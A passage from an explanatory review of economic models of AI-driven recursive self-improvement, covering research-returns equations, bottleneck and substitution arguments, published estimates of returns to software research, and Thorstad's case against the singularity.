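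The same calculation gives the opposite result for the economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, American research effort has doubled about four and a half times, while total factor productivity, at Gordon's rates, has doubled only about one and a half times. Each doubling of productivity therefore needed several times as much research as the one before, so a loop that worked only through general productivity would slow down.

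Both calculations leave things out. More transistors do not make an AI system think proportionately faster, as the stall in clock speeds shows. Chip designers also relied on ever better computers, and a count based on research spending may understate how much those computers contributed. American productivity also benefits from foreign research. Neither record covers research on AI software, where a loop of machines improving machines would probably begin.

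## 2013 to 2025: economic models of AI that does research

Neither Chalmers nor his critics could say how much each machine design would improve on the last. From 2013 the discussion moved towards economics, which already had equations for how research produces growth. The results of the new models depend mostly on how quickly research gets harder as technology improves and how easily machines can replace the inputs that stay scarce.

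### Returns on reinvested intelligence

An AI system can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or obtain more computers, which make it more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the gain from this process the return on cognitive reinvestment, and complained that formal models of growth had avoided the question of how large it is. Hanson's model of cheap machine workers, for example, included no machine that was smarter than a human or tried to design something smarter.

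He returned to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the time between generations as well as on k, just as the speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how long each round of improvement takes.

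Yudkowsky described three possible cases:

- **k below 1.** Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so the return on an amount of work w might be only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908. Adding this to the original work and trying again raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **k slightly above 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. AI might behave in the same way and raise the growth rate gradually as it takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
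- **k well above 1, with short delays.** Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains therefore do not seem to have become exponentially harder to improve. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could redesign its software.

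Yudkowsky favoured the last case, but the evidence from evolution is indirect because natural selection does not work as engineers do. He listed how difficulty for one relates to difficulty for the other among the open problems.

Yudkowsky's report gives no value for k and no date. Fermi was able to calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks because he understood how uranium atoms behave. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood intelligent algorithms well enough for a similar calculation. He wrote in *New report*, the post announcing the paper, that the report took only "some initial steps", and he hoped economists would continue the work.

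Bostrom offered a formula the following year in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, by the same amount every year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls.

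The formula is therefore consistent with almost any future, and only someone who already knows how recalcitrance will change can use it to predict a date. No one can measure recalcitrance in advance, because the only method is to observe how much progress a given effort produces. Bloom and colleagues later did this for human research, and their measure, research productivity, is roughly the inverse of Bostrom's recalcitrance.

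### The research equation

Economists who study growth had been using a more specific equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in a similar form in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research input (such as the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how the speed of technological progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ = 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating it. In the comments below Yudkowsky's announcement, one participant judged that a team's output grows almost in proportion to its size up to five people, but that a hundred or more bring "incredibly sublinear returns". Another gave the example of a chess team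 of 5,000, whose newest member would mostly consider moves that others had already considered.

The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β = 0, research never gets harder, as Solomonoff and the speed argument assumed. If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

When people do all the research and research input grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 2, research input that grows by 4% a year eventually makes technology grow by 2% a year. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research. It is also roughly the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and exactly that number when λ = 1.

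AI could change this by making research input depend on technology. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and A is the efficiency of their software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ·A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of technology now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because research gets harder. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The exponent p in the general growth equation equals 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1.

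The table follows two cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | λ = 1, β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 0.71 years | 1.19 years |
| Third | 0.50 years | 1.41 years |
| Fourth | 0.35 years | 1.68 years |
| Fifth | 0.25 years | 2 years |
| Total of all doublings | 3.4 years | No limit |

In the first case, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 3.4 years. In the second, each takes 1.19 times as long, so there is no explosion, but technology still doubles about 17 times in a century, improving more than a hundred thousandfold. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed, each doubling would have taken 2.38 times as long as the last, and there would have been fewer than six in the century. AI that does research could therefore greatly speed up technological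 progress even if r is below 1.

Growth can still be slow when r is just above 1. With λ = 1 and r = 1.05, the formula takes about 31 years to reach infinity, compared with 3.4 years when r = 2. The timing also depends on more than r. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but extra researchers add less and the formula takes 6.3 years. The length of the first doubling can't be inferred from r, because it depends on δ and on how much research the AI systems can do at the start.

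### Automating goods and automating ideas

The research equation covers the case in which AI does everything and all the gains feed back. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones placed it in a wider model where machines can take over some or all of the tasks involved in making goods and doing research. They distinguished Type I growth explosions, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, from Type II explosions, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. They thought that Kurzweil was predicting Type I and that Vinge seemed to be predicting Type II.

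A Type I explosion can happen even if people still do all the research. Suppose machines can make everything, including more machines, and output is A·K, where K is the number of machines and A is each machine's yearly output. If the economy saves a share s of its output and A grows at a rate g as technology improves, the economy grows at g + s·A, ignoring wear and tear. If g is 2%, s is 20% and each machine produces a quarter of its own value a year, growth is 7%. After 35 years, each machine is twice as productive and growth is 12%. After 70 years, growth is 22%.

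If machines also do all the research, there can be a Type II explosion. The economy spends some of its output on machines, the machines produce ideas, and the ideas raise output. Aghion and colleagues show that the explosion happens whenever φ is above 0 in their equation dA/dt = K·A^φ. In the notation of the research equation, λ is 1 and β is 1 − φ, so their condition is the same as r above 1. This economy-wide loop includes the link from technology to spending that Kurzweil's derivation left out.

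Their most surprising result is that output can become infinite while people still do some of the work. This requires the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to be 1. Extra machines can then always make up for a shortage of people, though less and less efficiently. In one example, machines do half the tasks in making goods and half in research, and β is 0.5. Output becomes infinite if doubling the level of technology, with the same people and machines, raises output by more than 41%.

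In an annotated copy of the chapter, Jones marks the last step of the published proof of this result as wrong. He refers readers to a corrected proof by Philip Trammell and another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### Bottlenecks

With an elasticity below 1, the outcome is very different. Tasks are then like links in a chain, and output depends mostly on the weakest ones. The simplest case has two equally important inputs and an elasticity of one half:

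output = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

Suppose that research needs thinking (X₁) and experiments (X₂), and that both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes thinking ten times as plentiful and experiments stay at 1, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase in thinking raises it to 1.98. Even infinite thinking would only double output, because the term 1/X₁ falls to zero but the experiments still have to be done.

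The limit depends heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one of two equal inputs becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times the original |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A bottleneck of this kind can stop an explosion even if r is above 1. If total research input can never exceed twice its original level, better technology soon stops adding to it. Research keeps getting harder, so growth slows.

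But the bottleneck may ease over time. Aghion and colleagues considered the case where machines take over a fixed share of the remaining research tasks every year, say 5% of whatever people still do. The same number of people can then concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of one half and plentiful machines, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples the amount of research, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and half as many tasks hold up the work. Growth settles at a higher constant rate, so there is still no explosion. But when only 1% of the tasks need people, the same researchers can produce 10,000 times as much research as they did without machines. That figure assumes that people can easily switch to the remaining tasks, and that adding more people to each task keeps helping.

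This model explains why two centuries of automation did not produce ever faster growth. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming shrank, for example, because machines made food so cheap that people now spend most of their money on other things, many of which still need a lot of human work. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over almost every task in the economy, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still receive about two thirds of all income.

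They got this result by choosing a suitable rate of automation. A different rate would have produced rising growth, and they admitted that economists did not know enough to choose between such assumptions. The simulation shows only that a future bottleneck is compatible with the historical record.

They also discussed limits that would remain even if machines could do every task. Research might get harder because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. AI could probably escape this problem, since it can absorb far more of what is already known. Research might also get harder because people find the easiest ideas first, and smarter researchers cannot change which ideas are left. Measurements of human research combine the two causes, so if the first is important, a value of β estimated from human history will be too high for AI.

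Natural laws could impose another limit. Between 1943 and 2016, the fastest computers became more than a hundred billion times faster, while power stations improved only modestly. Physics limits how efficiently an engine can turn heat into work. Even if an AI system became infinitely good at mental tasks, physical tasks that it could not speed up could still limit total output. The outcome would then depend on whether intelligence can also find much better ways of doing the physical work. Aghion and colleagues modelled both possibilities without deciding between them.

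AI might also hold back growth by removing companies' incentive to do research. If machines do one part of the research and people do the other, faster machines make each new product obsolete sooner. In the extreme case, competitors replace every invention as soon as it appears, so companies can't earn back what they paid people for their part, and growth fades. The argument fails if machines can do both parts or if governments pay for the research.

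### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus searched American economic data for signs of an approaching economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year.

He argued that cheaper computing alone does not show that growth will accelerate, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace these inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, computers eventually become so cheap that further improvement hardly affects growth. If it is above 1, businesses use more and more computing in place of labour, and growth accelerates.

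In his main simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to fit on the chart. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Workers' share of income shrinks, but total income grows fast enough that their pay still increases.

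Nordhaus then listed six signs that such a process would produce.

| Sign | American record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s and slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
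| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology becoming a larger share of capital | Rising, although the share of computer equipment recently fell | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains appearing outside information technology | No broad gains | Negative |

The two positive signs were changing slowly. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information technology would take more than a century to reach a similar level. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

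He also found that the share of consumer spending going to the fastest-improving goods had fallen slightly, which reduced growth by roughly 0.1% a year. A rising share would have increased growth, but not without limit, since the economy can never grow faster than its fastest-growing industry.

Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists the tests with some changes, including whether wage growth was accelerating, which it was not; it was slowing. One commenter thought the results were real evidence against a singularity soon, and would probably have put the chance of one by 2100 below half based on economic data alone. But the commenter also thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of recent data, and that even a singularity a century away would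 be among the most important facts about the future.

The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them with new data. They are best at detecting the gradual process that Nordhaus modelled, in which computers replace other inputs over several decades. As Hanson noted in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, the rate of innovation in this model never changes. Growth accelerates only because the economy uses more of the input that is improving fastest.

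Nordhaus knew that growth could also accelerate if technology fed back into research. He mentioned such models briefly and said economists had not taken the models' prediction of unlimited growth seriously, because productivity had not accelerated and the models left out diminishing returns. His tests do not measure λ or β, so they provide little evidence about whether AI that does research would start an intelligence explosion. The tests also extend past trends in a straight line, so they cannot show when a trend will break.

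This affects how much warning people would get. Nordhaus expected the signs to appear long before workers lost most of their share of income, which is reasonable if the process takes 70 years. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one year, AI software could go through all its doublings in less than four years, and capital's share of income might have barely changed by then.

### Modelling the transition

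In his 2021 report, Davidson asked whether economics could rule out a forecast by a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities would have been far too high if economists had good reason to expect steady growth of about 3% a year for the rest of the century, but Davidson found no such reason.

In 2023 he published a model of how long the change might take. It uses a quantity called effective compute, which combines the number of calculations available to an AI system with the efficiency of its algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result counts as a doubling of effective compute. The model then works as follows:

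1. Companies spend more on AI, while chips and algorithms improve. All three increase effective compute.
2. With more effective compute, AI systems can do a larger share of the mental tasks in the economy, starting with the easiest.
3. AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute increases faster.

Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily do 20% of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them.

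The estimate depends mainly on how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the early ones. Davidson's best guess was a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute rises tenfold every year, an increase that large takes four years, or less when AI systems help with the research. At the same rate, a factor of 100 would take two years, and a factor of 100 million would take eight. Nobody had measured the factor, because no AI system could do all mental tasks, so Davidson inferred it from comparisons with brains and with the tasks that AI systems could already do.

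The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute full automation needs. Davidson's central estimate was that training a system capable of it would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is lower, the transition starts earlier but can also take longer, because the AI research workforce and spending have had less time to grow.

In *GATE* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI put a similar loop inside a fuller model of the economy. One part of the model turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. A second calculates which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available to do them. A third calculates the economy's output and how much of it is invested in AI.

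*GATE* includes several factors that the simple research equation leaves out. A company with more effective compute can train a larger model, which can do new kinds of work, or run more copies of the one it has. Investing quickly costs extra, because factories and data centres take time to build. Users can limit how efficient hardware becomes and add an input in fixed supply, such as land. They can also choose whether people whose tasks AI has taken over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. Moving them to the remaining tasks eases bottlenecks, as in the example of researchers who concentrate on fewer tasks.

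The model produces a set of possible paths for growth, consumption, investment and the share of work that AI does. Epoch AI provides it as an interactive tool, so users can change the elasticity of substitution or the returns to research and see how the paths change. This makes it easier to find out which assumption two people disagree about, but the model doesn't give a single forecast that later events could prove right or wrong.

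Some of the model's assumptions seem likely to make its projected growth too fast. It assumes that a planner chooses investment to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real investors are uncertain, and they cannot collect all the benefits of their research because other companies copy it. Both problems would normally lead them to invest less, so Epoch AI included optional settings for uncertainty and for research whose benefits go to others. The model also ignores possible shortages of training data.

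Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The basic model includes no technological progress outside AI, so an AI's discovery of a better battery or a new drug does not raise productivity in the model. The list of tasks is also fixed. New kinds of work might emerge that people can do and AI cannot, which could raise output but could also create new bottlenecks. Epoch AI acknowledged these limitations and described the model as an initial step.

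## Why the models cannot yet say how fast progress will be

In the research equation, if AI does all the AI research, progress speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Fairly small differences in r lead to very different futures. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one year. With r = 1.44, efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after 5.2 years. With r = 0.83, software is only about 18 times as efficient by then as it was at the start. Both values of r are published estimates, for different kinds of software.

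### Estimates of r on both sides of 1

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for the American economy and for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Each range in the table has about a 90% probability of containing the true value. The first two ranges are approximations based on the published standard errors.

| Field | Best estimate of r | Range | Measure of research |
|---|---|---|---|
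| US total factor productivity | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Research spending divided by wages |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Authors of papers |
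| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Authors of papers |

Four of the six ranges include 1. The last four estimates also use very little data, because each depends on a single average rate of improvement. For computer vision, that rate was a doubling of efficiency every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

Stockfish has much better data, with 255 measurements of its strength, but the estimate of r depends on the method. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives r = 2.4, almost three times the estimate in the table. Division works well when both quantities have settled into steady growth. A young project can improve faster than its later steady rate for a while, because it still has easy gains to make.

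The American figures have the opposite problem, since research and productivity both rose very steadily. The two series are so similar that 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that the measured research had no effect on productivity. They did not conclude that research is useless, but these data alone cannot show that more researchers brought more growth. Bloom and colleagues used the same figures, so the same doubt applies to the fall in research productivity that they found.

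For AI itself, r depends on what counts as research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. One study found that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality fell by two-thirds every year, so efficiency tripled. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with staff, dividing the growth rates gives r = 1.2. If it grew as fast as the stock of chips, r is 0.92. Other estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. With effort growing 2.5-fold, r then ranges from 0.44 to 2.5.

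*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports newer central estimates from Ho and Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified. Eth and Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought also used the history of software. Cunningham and colleagues cite it, along with the work of Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that software progress does not accelerate by itself when the number of researchers is fixed. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from AI doing research.

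Even a reliable value of r would not be enough to predict whether progress will speed up, because the threshold of 1 applies only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other numbers. One is the percentage by which AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and the other is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. If r is 1.5 and the other numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.84, which is below 1, so progress slows down.

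### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI companies test ideas by running experiments on their chips. If AI makes much more thinking possible while the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well the extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments (the elasticity of substitution). Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

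The method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers will buy much more computing per researcher. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to wages, an elasticity of 2.58 would mean 380 times as much computing per researcher, an elasticity of 0.5 about three times as much, and an elasticity of zero no change.

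They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. This would mean that thinking can replace computing, and that a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. These models keep growing, so the price of one such experiment rises faster than wages even though computing gets cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment.

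The first version uses better data. But accounting for the size of the largest training runs reversed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The figures for research computing are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The two sources may define research differently, but the second ratio is 27 times the first.

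AI could also help researchers learn from smaller experiments. Someone who can predict how a full-sized model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making such predictions. If AI kept improving at them, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments.

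In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion requires a higher r. If computing and thinking each contribute half of the research input, r has to be above 2. Of the six estimates by Erdil and colleagues, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

Later models have not settled how fast progress will be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: getting more research from the same computing, and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. But by design it leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it covers only how machine thinking replaces human thinking.

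### Capability has no natural unit

Suppose an AI program solves 50% of the tasks on a test and gains ten percentage points every year. Suppose also that, if its methods had not improved, the program would have needed ten times as much computing for each of those gains.

| Year | Tasks solved | Computing the original program would need | Tasks attempted per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
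| 1 | 60% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 90% | 10,000 | 10 |

The same program shows linear growth in the second column, exponential growth in the third and hyperbolic growth in the fourth. The figure in the fourth column becomes infinite in year 5 because the program no longer fails.

Erdil and colleagues had to make this kind of choice for Stockfish, and they converted its Elo ratings into software efficiency with an exponential formula that counts about 99 extra points as a doubling. Their general rule is to choose a scale on which steady percentage growth in research eventually leads to steady percentage growth in output. This makes the research equation usable, but results on that scale can't be strong evidence for the equation, because the scale was chosen to suit it.

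Changing the scale used to measure efficiency can even move r from below 1 to above it. If we measured the square of Stockfish's efficiency, the growth rate would double and r would rise from 0.83 to 1.66. The strength of the feedback would not change, because doubling the squared measure would allow only 1.41 times as many AI researchers, while doubling efficiency allows twice as many.

If better software only lets the same chips run more AI researchers, we can measure the improvement by counting them. Improvement is harder to measure when the researchers become cleverer, because nobody knows how many average scientists are worth one brilliant scientist, and the answer probably varies from problem to problem. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody understands this well enough to write down the full equation, and they suggest measuring directly how much faster research goes when AI improves.

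### No earlier technology has supplied its own researchers

All the estimates above come from research in which people did most or all of the work. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, and they assume that AI did none of the research at the four companies up to then, though they call 2024 borderline.

The nearest precedent is the feedback between population and invention that Alexander described, but each generation took decades to grow up, and few of its members became inventors. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but a faster computer has not been able to do an engineer's whole job.

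To use data on human research, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity and assume that all research effort contributes to progress in the same way. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A thousand copies of one AI model might all have the same ideas, which would make λ smaller than it is for people. But the copies might share what they learn much more easily than people do, and a new copy would not need years of education.

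In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. This shows that AI can contribute to its own development, but to estimate r, researchers would also need to know how much more effort the next 1% takes.

Even a clear acceleration could be temporary. Suppose that training an AI model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Efficiency might rise faster and faster for a few months, but the other process would still need as much computing as before, so the total could never fall below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. Someone who measured the feedback during one would find it above the threshold and could wrongly conclude that the acceleration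 would continue.

### From faster AI research to faster technology

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. AI systems may improve fastest at work that a computer can check easily, such as making a program run faster. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities, so it could keep accelerating while AI improved slowly at management or medicine.

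Most technologies also depend on physical work and on other people's decisions. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and nine years to test and approve. Even if AI reduced discovery to almost nothing, the drug would still take about nine years to reach patients, down from twelve.

A delay need not lower the rate of progress, however. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs and hospitals can test them all, ten times as many will reach patients once the nine years have passed. If hospitals can't test more drugs than before, more will reach patients only if AI picks candidates that fail less often. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long each stage takes and how much work it can handle at once. These figures differ between drugs, power stations and software.

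Slow innovation in some industries can also hold back others that need their products, according to research by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, which Fisher and Severini cite. A better design for an electric aeroplane, for example, has little value until someone makes a light enough battery. AI might speed up the battery research too, but the aeroplane would still depend on its results.

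Slow adoption could also affect AI research. AI companies use their revenue to buy more chips, which lead to better AI and more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software. The loop can still operate before AI visibly affects national output, because a single company can grow very quickly while remaining a small part of the economy.

### Forecasts change what people do

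Most of the models either fix the amount spent on research or calculate it from a rule, but people decide how much to spend partly based on what they expect AI to do. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting one because AI systems will eventually help make smarter ones. A company that believes this has a reason to spend heavily before the feedback loop exists.

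Vinge similarly argued in 1993 that competition would push people to build superhuman machines. Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

The same belief can lead to restrictions. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General had cited the warning and proposed steps towards international rules for AI. A forecast of rapid progress might therefore make progress faster or slower, depending on who believes it and what they do.

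This problem also affects estimates of r. Extra researchers can speed up a field's progress, but a field that is progressing quickly also attracts more researchers. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to separate these effects in the Stockfish data, and said the resulting error could go in either direction.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and his five reasons for doubt concern what happens after that.

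Thorstad first argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad is right to demand a lot of evidence for such a curve. His objection has less force against the claim that AI will make research several times faster for a few years, which would still matter enormously. He says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, though they are highly contentious.

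The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that this decline comes mostly from the problems getting harder rather than from the researchers, so machines would face it too. People who expect an explosion can agree, because the research equation already includes the effect as β. Thorstad is right that a small fall in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement, but the number of AI researchers also grows over those rounds. An explosion is impossible only if the difficulty of research grows faster than the research effort, and the estimates of r do not show which grows faster.

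His third reason is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest is sped up. That limit holds for that program, but researchers can sometimes replace the program with one that does not need the slow part, and even a tenfold increase would be a dramatic change. Whitfill and Wu could not settle whether experiments are a bottleneck of this kind.

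Physical limits are the fourth reason. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Such limits will eventually stop growth, but they do not determine how fast it can be before then. They restrict hardware more than software. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms alone had cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026. Algorithms must have limits too, but nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to them.

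Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, yet few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

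How strong this argument is depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for Felten's chess ratings. Forecast accuracy, for example, can't keep rising exponentially because it can't exceed 100%. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure of performance that rises exponentially. Training efficiency has done so, and it affects how much AI research a company can afford, but it is only a partial answer because it measures cost rather than intelligence.

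Thorstad also examines two arguments for the singularity. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, as a designer of machines, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that Turing's advantage as a designer may not have been small. This seems right, since one early success gives little reason to expect a hundred more in a row.

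Bostrom had assumed that capability doubled every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, and inferred that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, citing Bloom and colleagues. But this correction alone does little to weaken Bostrom's inference, because the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while the effort rose only 18-fold. The effort needed for each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

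Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore depends on his last reason, that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. He is probably right about that too. If so, we cannot tell from Moore's law whether intelligence is getting easier or harder to improve. His arguments justify low confidence in growth through many orders of magnitude, but they are a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in the next few years.

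### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they have different views of history and technological change, not because they disagree about technical facts. They think everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- How far ahead can anyone forecast technology?
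- Will new ideas overcome obstacles faster than new obstacles appear?

In their view, none of the possible answers can be proved scientifically.

The argument between Kurzweil and Modis over S-curves fits this description. Kurzweil says he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off, and the data they had could not settle that question.

But later data can settle some of it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini note that the share in the United States is now around 92%. They also describe a much older forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who extended the pattern of growth in coal production to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Both forecasts came from views of history, but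 events showed that they were wrong.

People who agree about history can still disagree about AI. Two economists could accept the same account of the past 10,000 years but disagree about whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, which is a factual question about how AI research works.

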